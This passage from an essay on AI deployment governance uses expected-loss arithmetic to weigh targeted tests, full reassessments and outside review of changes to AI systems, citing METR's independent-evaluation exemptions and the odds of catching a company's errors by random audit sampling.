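Targeted tests reduce the expected loss by 0.5 × p × $10 million, so they are worth their cost if p is above 0.2 per cent. Below that, the company should just record its decision. A full reassessment reduces the expected loss by a further 0.3 × p × $10 million but costs $190,000 more, so it is better only if p is above about 6.3 per cent. If the possible loss were $100 million, both thresholds would be a tenth as high.

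Nobody will know p this precisely, but the calculation shows why three outcomes make more sense than two, and why an honest company might still make bad decisions. Suppose the company would bear only a tenth of the $10 million, and its customers and their clients would bear the rest. If it counted only its own losses, it would choose a full reassessment over targeted tests only if p were above 63 per cent.

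Outside review is therefore most valuable when most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. But it is slower, and outside reviewers initially know much less about the system than the people who built it. If they had to approve every case of read-only access to a calendar, they would have little time left to review agents that can spend money. A reasonable compromise would be for the company to handle small changes itself, have staff who aren't responsible for the launch run targeted tests, and bring in outside reviewers for full reassessments.

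METR's example framework has independent evaluators test a model alongside the developer's own staff. The developer can skip independent evaluation if it can't find anyone qualified despite an early search, or if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one it has already assessed. To use the second exemption, it must have found no differences in deployment that could foreseeably and materially increase the risk. Adding a new browser could therefore make independent evaluation necessary again, even if the weights were the same.

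An auditor could check a company's small decisions by reading a random sample of them. Suppose the company made 200 decisions in a year and got 10 wrong. If the auditor reads 30, there is about an 81 per cent chance that the sample includes at least one mistake, though she will recognise it only if the company wrote down its reasons. If the company made just one mistake, the chance is 15 per cent. Sampling is therefore much better at catching a company that too readily decides a change needs no new assessment than at catching a single bad decision, even if that decision is the one that causes the harm.
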